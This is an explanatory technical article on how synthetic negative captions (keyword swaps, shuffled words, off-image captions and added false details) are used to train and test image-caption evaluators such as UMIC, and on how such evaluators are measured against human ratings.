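# Synthetic hard negatives for training caption evaluators

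## Background: scoring captions with a trained model

Image captioning systems generate sentences that describe pictures. A caption evaluator is a model that scores the quality of a caption for a given image, so that developers can compare these systems without asking people to read every output. Training an evaluator takes both good and bad captions, but human ratings that mark captions as bad are scarce. Many developers therefore use synthetic negatives, which are bad captions that a program makes, usually by altering a good caption or attaching it to the wrong picture. The evaluator learns to score the good caption above the bad one. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021) trained an evaluator called UMIC (Unreferenced Metric for Image Captioning) on four kinds of synthetic negative at once.

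Captions are hard to score mostly because one picture has many correct descriptions. For *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (2013), Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier collected five captions for each of 8,000 photographs. For a picture of a stunt cyclist, one person wrote "Bmx biker jumps off of ramp" and another wrote "Bike rider jumping obstacles". Both are correct, but they have no exact words in common. Captions can also be more or less specific, so two correct ones may not mention the same things.

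### Scores from reference captions

The older automatic scores compare the candidate with reference captions, which people wrote for the same image. BLEU, which captioning researchers adopted from machine translation, measures how many of the candidate's word sequences also occur in the references. CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), now very widely used, lists every sequence of one to four words in each sentence and gives less weight to sequences that occur in the captions of many images. It then takes the cosine similarity between the candidate's weighted list and each reference's list, and averages over the references. The CIDEr-D variant multiplies the result by ten, which is why CIDEr scores above 1 are common.

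Lee and colleagues give an example of how much a caption's CIDEr score can depend on the reference. The picture shows a dog in the snow with a stick in its mouth, and the candidate caption is "A dog standing on the snow with a dog". The candidate scores 3.166 against the reference "A dog standing in the snow with a stick in its mouth", but 0.281 against "A little dog holding sticks in its mouth". Both references are correct, but the first shares the phrases "a dog standing" and "the snow with a" with the candidate, while the second shares only the words "a" and "dog". People gave the caption 1.875 out of 5 on average. Lee and colleagues point out in their slides that people can see the mistake without a reference, because there is only one dog in the picture.

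Adding references makes overlap scores agree better with people. In a pilot study by Vedantam and colleagues, the agreement between people and a version of ROUGE, another overlap score, rose from 0.63 with one reference to 0.77 with five. But somebody has to write the references, and false matches remain. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) cites two real captions, one about a girl on a tennis court and one about a giraffe in a green field, that overlap scores rate as similar because both contain "standing on top of a". The paper proposes a score, also called SPICE, that instead compares the objects, attributes and relations that a parser extracts from the sentences. This score avoids much of the problem but still doesn't use the image.

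### Scores from the image and the caption alone

Reference-free scoring needs only the image and the candidate caption. It usually starts from a model that somebody has already trained on a very large number of image–text pairs. The best known is CLIP, whose developers used 400 million pairs from the web. CLIP consists of two separate networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector (512 numbers in the commonly used version). Training pushes the vectors of true pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, found that the cosine similarity between the caption vector *c* and the image vector *v* already works well as a quality score:

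CLIPScore(*c*, *v*) = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale. Raw cosines run from about 0 to 0.4, so a cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75.

CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately and compares only the two final vectors. UNITER (Chen, Li et al., 2019), the model underlying UMIC, processes them together. An object detector picks out regions of the image, and a single transformer network takes in both the regions and the words. A small output layer, the matching head, then turns the network's joint summary of image and sentence into a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the two belong together. Chen and colleagues trained the head on true pairs and on pairs in which they had replaced the image or the sentence with a random one.

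So UNITER has already been trained on bad captions, but nearly all of them describe something else entirely and can be rejected without closely comparing sentence and picture. UMIC is UNITER after further training on synthetic negatives. In one of the examples Lee and colleagues chose to show UMIC's strengths, the photograph shows two giraffes and the candidate caption is "three giraffes standing in a field of grass". The average human rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.200. UNITER's matching head gave the caption 0.770, and UMIC gave it 0.352.

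### Where the bad captions come from

The most direct way to train an evaluator is to have it predict people's ratings, but ratings cost money. Lee and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.20 to rate four captions and wanted five workers per caption, which comes to 25 cents a caption. At that price, one rated bad caption for each of the 414,000 good captions in UMIC's training set would have cost about $100,000. More ratings are available now than in 2021. *EXPERT* (2025) describes Polaris, a 2024 collection with 131,020 human judgements, and *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (2025) introduces Spica, which has 2.5 times as many. These collections weaken the case for synthetic negatives somewhat, but generating bad captions with a rule still costs far less than paying people to rate them.

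Ordinary captioning datasets are big enough for training, but they contain only captions that people wrote to fit the picture. An evaluator that gave every caption full marks would fit such data perfectly. To supply bad captions, a program applies a rule that damages a reference caption in a known way, then labels the result as worse than the original. UMIC's rules swap keywords, substitute captions from other images, repeat or remove words, and shuffle the word order.

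However, the program doesn't use the picture, so its label is a guess. The table below uses invented ratings and scores to show what can happen with the two giraffes.

| Caption | Kind | People's rating (1–5) | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| two giraffes standing next to each other in a field | positive | 5 | 0.9 |
| a man swinging a baseball bat at a ball | negative (easy) | 1 | 0.1 |
| three giraffes standing next to each other in a field | hard negative | 2 | 0.6 |
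| two animals standing next to each other in a field | false negative | 4 | 0.4 |

A positive is a caption used as a correct example in training, here the reference caption. A negative is a caption labelled as wrong in the training data. The baseball caption is an easy negative because nothing in it fits the photograph. "Three giraffes" is a hard negative because it is so close to the correct caption that a model has trouble telling them apart. The last caption is a false negative. The rule swapped "giraffes" for "animals" and labelled the result wrong, but the new caption is still true of the picture. An evaluator trained on many false negatives learns to give low scores to correct captions.

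### Kendall's tau

Researchers test an evaluator by its human correlation, meaning how well its ranking of captions agrees with people's ratings. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. It goes through every possible pair of captions. A pair is concordant if people and the evaluator prefer the same caption, and discordant if they prefer opposite ones. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (number of pairs)

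The four captions in the table make six pairs. People and the evaluator agree on five of them. In the sixth, people prefer "two animals", which is true, but the evaluator gives "three giraffes" a higher score. So τ = (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1, a fully reversed ranking gives −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. Many papers multiply τ by 100.

On a scale with four or five steps, people often give two captions the same mark, and such a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. Suppose people had given "three giraffes" a 1, the same as the baseball caption. Now *C* is 4 and *D* is 1, and the plain formula gives 0.50, even though no evaluator score could have made the tied pair concordant. Two variants correct for ties. Tau-b reduces the denominator according to the number of tied pairs, here to √(5 × 6), which gives 0.55. Tau-c adjusts for the number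 of distinct marks and gives 0.56.

Lee and colleagues use tau-c for one of their datasets and tau-b for two others. Hessel and colleagues found that switching from tau-b to tau-c raised CIDEr's correlation on one test set from 35 to 38. How researchers handle multiple ratings matters more. For SPICE on Flickr8k, tau-c is 44.9 if they count each of three ratings as a separate data point, and 52.9 if they average the three first. A gap of a few points between two papers may therefore come entirely from how they calculated the correlation.

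### The four test sets

Lee and colleagues tested UMIC on four collections of human judgements. They made one of these, CapEval1k, themselves. The other three, Flickr8k, Composite and PASCAL-50S, were already standard, and recent papers such as *DISCODE* (2025) still use them.

Flickr8k uses photographs from the collection by Hodosh and colleagues. People wrote all of its candidate captions, but mostly for other pictures: a retrieval system picked captions out of a common pool and attached them to images. Three experts rated each match from 1 to 4. According to the instructions that *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) reproduces, a 4 means that the sentence contains no errors and a 1 means that it has nothing to do with the image. There are 5,822 rated captions for 1,000 images, and researchers normally drop 158 of them because they also appear among the references.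 (A companion set, Flickr8k-CF, has yes-or-no judgements from crowd workers on 47,830 image–caption pairs.)

Lee and colleagues fault Flickr8k because most of its ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are below 0.2. The ratings are this low because a retrieved caption usually has little to do with the picture. Captioning systems tend instead to write sentences that are roughly right with a detail wrong, and Flickr8k has few of those. It also resembles the task on which Chen and colleagues trained UNITER's matching head, so a good result on Flickr8k is weak evidence that an evaluator can grade captions that are only slightly wrong.

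Aditya, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *From Images to Sentences through Scene Description Graphs using Commonsense Reasoning*, collected the ratings in Composite to test their own captioning system. The candidates for each image are one human caption, one from their system and one from an earlier neural system. (Lee and colleagues mistakenly describe all three as model output.) Crowd workers rated each caption from 1 to 5 for relevance, and separately for thoroughness. The set covers 3,995 images, and papers usually count 11,985 judgements, although *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* found a fourth candidate for many images.

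In Composite, most scores lie near 0 or near 1. Lee and colleagues attribute this to having a single rater for each caption and to the crude captions that older systems produced. The crude captions probably explain much of it. In the averages that Aditya and colleagues report, human captions score about 4.7 for relevance on every image source, while the two systems score between 1.9 and 2.8. With candidates that far apart, the ratings would cluster near the two ends even with more raters, and an evaluator can do well just by telling human captions from machine ones. Scores on Composite also depend on whether the human candidate, which is one of the image's five references, stays in the reference list. If it does, an overlap metric compares the sentence with itself. Hessel and colleagues found that this raises CIDEr's tau-c from 38 to 52.

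PASCAL-50S uses pairwise comparisons instead of ratings. Vedantam and colleagues gathered 50 captions for each of 1,000 images, then made 4,000 candidate pairs from human captions and the output of five captioning systems. Crowd workers saw a reference caption and two candidates, and chose the candidate more similar to the reference. The candidate chosen for most of the references counts as the better one, and an evaluator's score is the percentage of pairs in which it picks that candidate, so guessing gives 50%. The workers never saw the image, so they judged how close a caption was to what people usually write, which isn't quite the same as how well it fits the image. A quarter of the pairs contain a correct human caption and a human caption of a random other image. These are easy for almost any method, and even BLEU gets about 91% of them right in Hessel and colleagues' comparison. In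 another quarter, both captions are correct and written by humans, and most methods get only 50 to 65% right.

CapEval1k is a response to the faults in Flickr8k and Composite. It contains 1,000 captions by four captioning models that were fairly new at the time. Five crowd workers saw the image and five reference captions, then gave each caption one overall rating from 1 to 5. The rating took into account fluency (whether the caption is good English), relevance (whether it is true of the image) and descriptiveness (whether it covers the important details). The average ratings are spread much more evenly over the scale than in the two older datasets.

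The raters did not agree very well, though. Lee and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. At 0.37, the raters disagreed 63% as much as they would have by chance. Lee and colleagues call this "fair", following a guideline for a related family of statistics. Averaging five marks removes some of the noise, but the rest limits the correlation that any evaluator can reach on this set (UMIC's is 0.328). With only 1,000 captions, a difference of a point or two between evaluators on CapEval1k could easily be due to chance.

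## Which caption failures the negatives are meant to cover

Anyone who writes rules for synthetic negatives must first decide which failures the evaluator should learn to mark down. Some developers, such as Cui, Yang and colleagues (2018) in *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning*, look for bad captions that an existing evaluator scores too highly, then add similar captions to the training data. Others, such as Lee and colleagues for UMIC, collect captions that people rated badly, sort the errors into types and write a rule for each type.

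### Repairing known blind spots

Cui and colleagues assumed that a good machine caption is one that passes for human. They trained a classifier to distinguish captions written by people from those of three captioning systems, given the image. Its quality score is the estimated probability that a person wrote the caption. Training needs no ratings, because the source of each caption is already known.

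The classifier separated human captions from machine captions very well, but it relied largely on word frequency, because people used many more rare words than the captioning systems of the time. It also tended to score strings of random words as human, since they contain many rare words too. It gave high scores to human captions of other images as well, so its scores depended little on the image.

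To fix this, Cui and colleagues added three kinds of spoiled caption to the training data, all labelled as not human:

- **Captions of similar images.** The program takes a human caption from one of the γ% of training images that most resemble the given image.
- **Permuted words.** It shuffles γ% of the words in a reference caption, and at least two.
- **Random words.** It replaces γ% of the words, and at least two, with random words from the vocabulary.

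The parameter γ sets how heavily a caption is damaged, from 0% (the original caption) to 100%. When the negative is a caption from another image, a low γ means that image is very similar to the given one, which makes the caption a hard negative and sometimes a false one. At 100%, the caption can come from any image. The training data also included captions that a program sampled at random to widen the vocabulary. Each of the three transformations supplied about one in nine negatives.

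Cui and colleagues then measured how far an evaluator's scores fall as the damage grows. If *s*(γ) is the average score at strength γ, scaled so that undamaged human captions get 1, the robustness score is the area under the curve:

*R* = ∫ *s*(γ) dγ, for γ from 0 to 1

Lower values are better. An evaluator whose score doesn't change with the damage gets 1, and one whose score falls in a straight line to zero gets 0.5. On permuted and random words, the classifier trained with spoiled captions did better than all the overlap metrics and SPICE. CIDEr and SPICE did well on captions of similar images but badly on damaged sentences. The comparison is biased toward the classifier, though, because the test captions were made with the same rules as its training captions.

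Training on the same spoiled captions was not enough for a linear version of the classifier, which still gave high scores to captions of other images. Cui and colleagues suspect that image and caption interact too little in this version, and the arithmetic supports their explanation. A linear score is the sum of one term for the image and one for the caption. The image term is the same for every candidate caption of a given picture, so the classifier ranks any two captions the same way whatever the picture shows. Adding a hidden layer solved the problem.

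The best-known result is a system-level correlation, which compares the average scores of whole captioning systems instead of single captions. It uses 12 entries to a 2015 competition on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with about five human captions each. Adding the negatives raised the classifier's Pearson correlation with the percentage of captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption from 0.821 to 0.939. It also raised the correlation with the percentage of captions that people took for human writing from 0.807 to 0.949. SPICE, the best of the other metrics, reached 0.759 and 0.750 on the two measures.

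With only 12 entries, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.821 runs from about 0.47 to 0.95, which includes 0.939. There may be only 11 entries, since Hessel and colleagues found that two of the teams had submitted identical captions for the images used here. People had also judged the systems on a different set of images, for which at least those two teams had submitted different captions.

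The classifier had another advantage because Cui and colleagues trained it afresh for each entry, on half of that entry's captions, and scored the other half. *LCEval* (2020) mentions this split when it compares the classifier with other metrics, none of which were trained on the entries' captions. The result therefore shows how well a classifier can learn to recognise one system's output, which is easier than scoring captions from a system absent from its training data.

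The gain on single captions was small: on Flickr8k's expert ratings, the classifier's Kendall's tau was 0.466, against 0.456 for SPICE. All the training negatives for this test were off-image captions (well-formed captions from other images), so the result doesn't show whether permuted or random words make useful negatives. Flickr8k's bad captions are also mostly off-image, so the training negatives matched the test unusually well.

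### Surveying errors

Lee and colleagues picked 100 of the lowest-rated captions from each of Flickr8k and Composite. They sorted the main errors into three types: captions that are relevant but have wrong keywords, captions unrelated to the image, and captions with broken grammar. To generate negatives, they wrote one rule for wrong keywords, one for unrelated captions, and two for broken grammar. One of the grammar rules repeats or removes words, and the other changes their order.

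This survey reveals less about common errors in model-generated captions than Lee and colleagues suggest, because by their own account the candidates in Flickr8k are retrieved human captions. Half of the survey therefore mostly confirms that the dataset pairs captions with the wrong pictures. The choice of 100 was also rather arbitrary, since so many Flickr8k ratings are at or near the minimum that far more than 100 captions must tie for the lowest rating.

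Composite contains machine captions, but they come from two systems that were six years old when UMIC appeared. One of them, by Aditya and colleagues, detected objects and scenes, linked them in a graph and filled in sentence templates. Its mistakes are weak evidence about the neural systems that came later. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 captions came from each system, or how often each error type occurred. Taking the lowest-rated captions also favours gross failures, because a caption with one wrong detail tends to get a middling rating.

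For *Room for improvement in automatic image description* (2017), van Miltenburg and Elliott checked 1,014 captions from a single neural captioner and sorted the errors into 20 types. They found at least one error in 80% of the captions and marked 26% as unrelated to the image. The other errors mostly concerned particular words: the colour of clothing (195 cases), the activity (168), the type of clothing (104), a person's gender (98), the scene (91) and the number of things (61).

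These counts support two of UMIC's three types, wrong keywords and unrelated captions. The boundaries between the finer types are less certain. A second annotator found only about 55% of the same error labels, partly because one mistake can have several corrections. If a caption mentions a red shirt and the woman is wearing a black shirt and a red skirt, either the colour or the garment could be wrong.

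Van Miltenburg and Elliott deliberately ignored grammar. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) did examine it in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, using captions by four strong captioning models for 500 COCO images. They had planned to rate fluency from 1 to 5, but nearly every caption was fluent, so they switched to small deductions from the total score. The average deduction was 0.01 points. So two of UMIC's four rules cover a failure that good captioners had largely stopped making by the time UMIC came out. Repetition hadn't disappeared entirely, though. One caption that Lee and colleagues showed their raters was "two ducks swimming in the water in a body of water".

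Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did such a survey more carefully for audio captions, which describe sound recordings. In *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?*, they read the output of actual captioning systems and found five common fluency errors: unfinished sentences, repeated events, repeated adverbs, missing conjunctions and missing verbs. They then wrote rules to reproduce these errors in good captions. For example, one rule makes an unfinished sentence by adding "and a" to the end of a caption.

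They then tested the resulting error detector on 723 machine captions they had labelled by hand. When the detector flagged a caption, it was right 96.8% of the time, and it caught 76.4% of the captions with a fluency problem. Lee and colleagues report no comparable test for UMIC's error types.

### Matching failures to rules

The table below uses invented captions for a photograph of two giraffes in a field.

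| Failure | Example | Rule in UMIC | Rule in Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object, action or attribute | two zebras standing in a field | swapped keywords | random words |
| Unrelated caption | a man swinging a baseball bat | captions of other images | captions of similar images |
| Repeated or missing words | two giraffes standing in a field field | repetition and removal | none |
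| Wrong word order | two field giraffes in standing a | changed word order | permuted words |
| Wrong number or position | three giraffes standing in a field | none | random words, by chance |
| Omitted content | two giraffes | none | none |
| Vague wording | some animals outdoors | none | none |
| False detail in a long caption | three correct sentences, then "A wooden fence runs behind them." | none | none |

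UMIC's keyword rule replaces only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so it leaves number words and prepositions unchanged. The omission of numbers is odd, because van Miltenburg and Elliott found many number errors. UMIC's low score for "three giraffes" suggests that training on other swaps helps it detect wrong numbers to some extent, but that is a single hand-picked caption.

### Failures that no rule covers

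Every rule in the table makes a caption false or badly written. A caption can also be true and well written but leave out the most interesting thing in the picture. Kasai and colleagues rated this separately, scoring captions from 1 to 5 for precision (whether the caption is accurate) and for recall (how much of the important content it mentions). One of their photographs shows a broken fire hydrant spraying water over a street and making a rainbow. Two machine captions mentioned the hydrant and the water but not the rainbow, and got 5 for precision and 3 for recall. The human caption mentioned the rainbow and got 5 for both, but its CIDEr score was lower than either machine caption's.

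Vague wording also lowers recall. "A small animal" correctly describes an otter but gives the reader much less information. Van Miltenburg and Elliott had noticed that even the accurate captions in their sample were much more general than what people write. Across the 500 images that Kasai and colleagues used, the best captioner scored 0.38 points below the human captions in recall and 0.28 below in precision.

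The CapEval1k raters also took descriptiveness into account, but none of UMIC's negatives trains it to give a lower score to a correct caption that lacks detail. UMIC's removal rule deletes words at random, which usually breaks the sentence rather than leaving a correct but less detailed caption.

A rule could instead cut a whole phrase, turning "two giraffes standing in a field" into "two giraffes". It could also be written to replace "giraffes" with "animals". Both captions would still be true, so the evaluator should lower their scores only slightly. The right amount depends on what matters in the picture, which a program can't determine without access to the picture.

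Some later evaluators handle omissions in other ways. *InfoMetIC* (2023) separately scores how much of the image the caption covers, and this score agrees with Kasai and colleagues' recall ratings better than InfoMetIC's precision score does. *SPECS* (2025), a metric for long captions, is meant to raise the score slightly for each correct detail and lower it for omissions and false details.

Long captions matter more now because models have become so good at short ones. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images. In one-sentence descriptions, recent models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 hardly ever missed, misidentified or invented an important object. The sample is small, but half of it was film stills of complicated social scenes, which the models from before 2023 described badly.

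Current models still get details wrong when they write captions of several sentences. For *HalDec-Bench* (2026), Saito, Shinoda and colleagues had annotators check about 104,000 sentences, mostly from long captions by a range of models. Even one of the strongest captioners made an error in 6.5% of its sentences. If errors in different sentences were independent, about half of its ten-sentence captions would contain at least one. For many of the models, the most common errors concerned attributes such as colour and texture.

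Keyword swaps can produce a wrong colour, but UMIC's training data contained such errors only in single sentences of about ten words. Saito and colleagues also tested TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on synthetic negatives. Given one correct and one incorrect sentence, it scored the correct one higher about 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Gemini 3 Pro did so 80% of the time. The negatives may not explain TripletCLIP's low score, since BLIP, another older image–text model, did about as badly, and TripletCLIP is far smaller than Gemini 3 Pro.

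### The failure list behind a translation metric

Developers of translation metrics have the same problem. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) describe Google's metric of that name, which predicts a quality score from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). They trained it mainly on human ratings and added synthetic examples of failures that earlier versions had often missed. The last two columns show how often the metric correctly ranked the two translations in a test pair, without and with synthetic training data.

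| Category | How the program makes it | Label | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | uses an empty string | 25 | 51% | 94% |
| Gibberish | samples random words in the right language | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| Fluent but unrelated | takes the reference for another text | 25 | 81% | 99% |
| Undertranslation | removes a sentence, or the last 20–80% of the words | 5–25 | 69% | 96% |
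| Duplication | writes the translation twice | 25 | 88% | 94% |
| Missing punctuation | removes the final mark from the reference | 1 | 84% | 85% |
| Match with the reference | copies the reference (a good example) | 0 | 76% | 80% |

Much of this list resembles the caption rules. Gibberish corresponds to random words, and fluent but unrelated translations correspond to off-image captions. Nothing on the list corresponds to a keyword swap, though. Juraska and colleagues wanted synthetic examples only for failures that are rare in their human ratings, and wrong words are common in real translations. UMIC was trained without human ratings, so its rules had to cover the common failures too.

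The list includes omissions, in the form of undertranslation. Omissions are easier to label in translation because the source text determines what the translation has to contain. The labels are also graded, so a missing full stop is penalized far less than a missing sentence. Even so, the punctuation examples hardly helped. Juraska and colleagues suspect that the references were sometimes bad translations, in which case a label of 1 was much too generous.

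The large gains in the table come from test examples that Juraska and colleagues made with the same rules as the training examples. On real translations, the synthetic data made much less difference to the metric's agreement with professional raters. Agreement on individual translations changed by less than 0.6 percentage points in each language pair, and agreement on rankings of whole translation systems changed by up to 2.6 points. Both kinds of agreement rose for some language pairs and fell for others, and each version was trained only once. Fixing a blind spot may therefore do little to improve agreement with human raters on ordinary translations, perhaps because real systems seldom make these errors. Google kept the approach for the next version of the metric, mixing a small share of these synthetic examples into the training data (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and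 GemSpanEval*).

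## Keyword-swapped captions

Many of the errors that van Miltenburg and Elliott counted were wrong words in sentences that otherwise fitted the image. Keyword-swapped captions imitate these errors. A program replaces one or more content words in a reference caption so that it should no longer fit the image. Finding replacements that are false but believable is difficult because most such programs have no access to the image.

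### UMIC's substitution rule

Lee and colleagues illustrate their rule with the reference caption "a woman hugging a girl who is holding a suitcase". The rule has three steps:

1. **Tag the words.** A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, a verb, an article and so on.
2. **Choose the words to replace.** The program picks 30% of the words at random, but only nouns, verbs and adjectives, since these usually name something visible. Here they are "woman", "hugging", "girl", "holding" and "suitcase". (A tagger would also count "is" as a verb.)
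3. **Draw the replacements.** For each chosen word, the program draws another word with the same tag from a dictionary of words in the training captions. A noun replaces a noun, so the sentence keeps its structure.

Lee and colleagues chose 30% because machine captions have about ten words, of which about three are keywords. Taken literally, this would replace every keyword in a typical caption, producing an unrelated caption rather than a relevant one with a mistake. The suitcase caption has ten words and five keywords, so two would remain.

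However, the negative that Lee and colleagues print for this caption changes only one keyword, "woman" to "boy". The program may instead give each keyword a 30% chance of replacement, which would change 1.5 of the five on average. About one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), it would change none of them, and the "negative" would be identical to the original unless the program tried again.

The first negative below is the printed one. The other two are invented, but the rule could produce either.

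| Negative | Replacements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a boy hugging a girl who is holding a suitcase | woman → boy | hard negative |
| a woman hugging a child who is holding a suitcase | girl → child | false negative |
| a sandwich hugging a girl who is parking a cloud | woman → sandwich, holding → parking, suitcase → cloud | absurd sentence |

Swaps that produce absurd sentences do less harm than swaps that produce false negatives, but they teach the evaluator little about images because it can reject the sentences from the text alone.

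### How many words to change

Replacing several words makes false negatives rarer. If one replacement in ten leaves a caption true, and the replacements are independent, a caption with three replacements stays true only one time in a thousand. ("A lady hugging a child who is holding a bag" is an example.) But three wrong words are much easier to notice than one, so an evaluator trained on such captions gets little practice with captions like "three giraffes standing in a field of grass", where only one word is wrong.

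Later developers mostly change one thing in a caption at a time. *Teaching Structured Vision & Language Concepts to Vision & Language Models* (Doveh, Arbelle et al., 2022) explains why CLIP needs such negatives. CLIP learns to match images and captions in random batches, and two pictures in a batch rarely contain the same objects, so it can find the right caption from the objects alone, without learning which of them is brown or what they are doing. This shortcut fails on a negative that mentions the same objects but gets one attribute wrong.

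Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* that a text encoder can be optimal for CLIP's training objective and still be insensitive to replaced, swapped or added words. The proof assumes idealised encoders and unlimited data, so it doesn't show how insensitive any real model is.

### Choosing the replacement

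Replacing a word with another that has the same part-of-speech tag keeps the sentence grammatical, but the result may not make sense. *Verbs in Action* (Momeni, Caron and colleagues, 2023), which generates negatives for video captions, uses the example "a man washes his face". Replacing "washes" with "jumps", a verb in the same form, gives "a man jumps his face", which is meaningless.

Replacements from the same category are usually more sensible. Doveh and colleagues wrote word lists for several categories, including colour, size, material and spatial relations. When a caption contains a word from one of the lists, the program swaps it for a random word from the same list, so "a big brown dog" can become "a big yellow dog". False negatives are fairly unlikely because a brown dog is seldom also yellow. Antonyms exclude each other even more clearly, but few nouns have antonyms.

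Word lists cover only the words the developer thought of. Doveh and colleagues' second method instead uses a masked language model (BERT is the best-known example), which predicts a missing word from the words around it. The program parses the caption, picks a part of speech at random, hides one word of that kind and inserts one of the model's predictions. The predictions fit the sentence without any list, but they may also fit the picture, leaving the caption correct.

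Doveh and colleagues trained CLIP further on three million captioned web images, with and without these negatives. They tested each version on VL-Checklist, where each image has a correct caption and a copy with one word changed. The table shows how often each version scored the correct caption higher, for three kinds of test question. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
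|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 81.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% |
| Further training, no such negatives | 80.9% | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| With word lists | 83.9% | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| With a masked language model | 84.4% | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| With both | 85.1% | 73.9% | 78.7% |

The two methods did about equally well overall. Word lists were better for colours and materials, where a developer can easily list the options, and the masked language model was better for sizes. The comparison overstates how well both work, since the test captions have the same kind of one-word change as the training captions. Training on the negatives also lowered CLIP's average accuracy at ordinary image classification by one or two percentage points.

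Large language models can rewrite a caption more freely. Momeni and colleagues asked Google's PaLM for ten sentences with a different meaning, changing only the action verbs. PaLM turned "two brown horses eating grass" into "two brown horses running on the grass", adding "on the" to fit the new verb, which a rule that swaps single words can't do. PaLM didn't always follow the instruction. In one caption it changed "punching" to "talking" but also changed "dark" to "daylight". For "a person draws a dragon", its suggestions included "a person doodles a dragon", which could easily be true of the same video.

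In *Generating Enhanced Negatives for Training Language-Based Object Detectors*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared rules with language models as ways of making negatives. Their detectors have to find the objects that a description refers to, which is a different task from scoring captions. On one of their two test sets, a detector had an average precision of 22.7 before they added negatives. Rule-made replacements raised this to 24.1, and replacements by a language model raised it to 24.6. The best method, in which a language model imitated pairs of sentences written by people, reached 25.7. The gains were smaller on the other test set, but on both sets the simple rules achieved about half of the best method's gain.

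Zhao and colleagues also had two experts check 100 negatives from each method. The rules produced the most bad negatives, typically sentences that made no sense because the rule ignored the context. When a language model replaced single concepts, the bad negatives more often meant the same as the original. More believable replacements thus seem more likely to produce false negatives.

The frequency of each replacement word also matters, because an evaluator can learn to give captions low scores for containing a word that appears mainly in negatives. UMIC takes its replacements from the training captions, so each also occurs in correct captions. But if the program draws every word in the dictionary equally often, rare words become far more common in negatives than in correct captions. *HNC* (2026) avoids this by drawing replacements in proportion to their frequency in correct captions. Momeni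 and colleagues discard some of PaLM's sentences until each word's counts in negatives and correct captions roughly match.

### Swapped phrases and added details

A program can also swap two phrases within a caption or add a new one. Chen, Xiao and colleagues analyse three edits (replacement, swapping and addition), which test sets such as SugarCrepe also use.

Swapping "woman" and "girl" in the example gives "a girl hugging a woman who is holding a suitcase". Both captions use the same words and the hug is mutual, so the evaluator has to identify who is holding the suitcase. If a caption's only relation is symmetric, the swap doesn't change its meaning, as with "a dog next to a cat" and "a cat next to a dog". Other swaps produce nonsense, such as "a suitcase hugging a girl who is holding a woman".

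The test set *CREPE* (2022) swaps the attributes of two objects only if neither object already has the other's attribute. It checks this against the picture's scene graph, a list of the objects, attributes and relations that people have marked in the picture. For example, it may turn "a red car and a blue truck" into "a blue car and a red truck", but not if the annotators marked the truck as both blue and red.

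Adding a false detail makes a caption worse while keeping all of its original words. An example is adding "and an umbrella" to "a woman hugging a girl who is holding a suitcase" when the girl has no umbrella. UMIC has no rule that adds content, although captioning systems do mention objects that aren't in the image.

### What a false detail does to the score

In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether CLIP's similarity score falls when a true description gains a false detail. They had a language model split COCO captions into entity units, which are noun phrases such as "brown horse", and relation units, which link two entities, as in "horse near barn". For each unit, the model also wrote matched foils, copies with one part changed, such as "white horse" or "horse inside barn".

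The test compares a correct entity unit with a "half-truth", which is the same unit joined by "and" to a foil of another unit. The model passes if it scores the short, true description higher. The authors checked all the test examples against the images by hand and kept 509 for the main test.

CLIP passed only 34.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the false detail raised the score in about two-thirds of cases. By the standards of Kasai and colleagues, such a detail lowers precision and adds nothing to recall, so human raters would have no reason to prefer the longer description. CLIPScore depends on the same similarity and probably has the same weakness. UMIC may be less affected because UNITER processes the words and image regions together.

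Kargi and colleagues attribute the problem to training on whole captions without checking their parts. Their model, CS-CLIP, also learns to score each correct unit above its matched foil, such as "brown horse" above "white horse" for a picture of a brown horse. The table compares it with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on captions with shuffled words, and with two models that learned from the same foils inside whole captions.

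| Model | False entity added | False relation added |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.2% | 27.8% |
| NegCLIP | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| Entity foils in whole captions | 71.7% | 36.5% |
| Entity and relation foils in whole captions | 66.5% | 82.7% |
| CS-CLIP (foils of separate units) | 73.6% | 79.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the foils rather than from splitting the captions. When Kargi and colleagues trained on separate units but left out the matched foils, overall accuracy was 47.7%, against 76.4% for CS-CLIP. When they put the foils in whole captions instead, the results were nearly as good as CS-CLIP's, and slightly better for relations.

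The kind of foil matters, since training on entity foils alone left the model worse than NegCLIP at detecting false relations. UMIC's keyword rule may have the same weakness, because it can replace "holding" but never changes "on" to "under".

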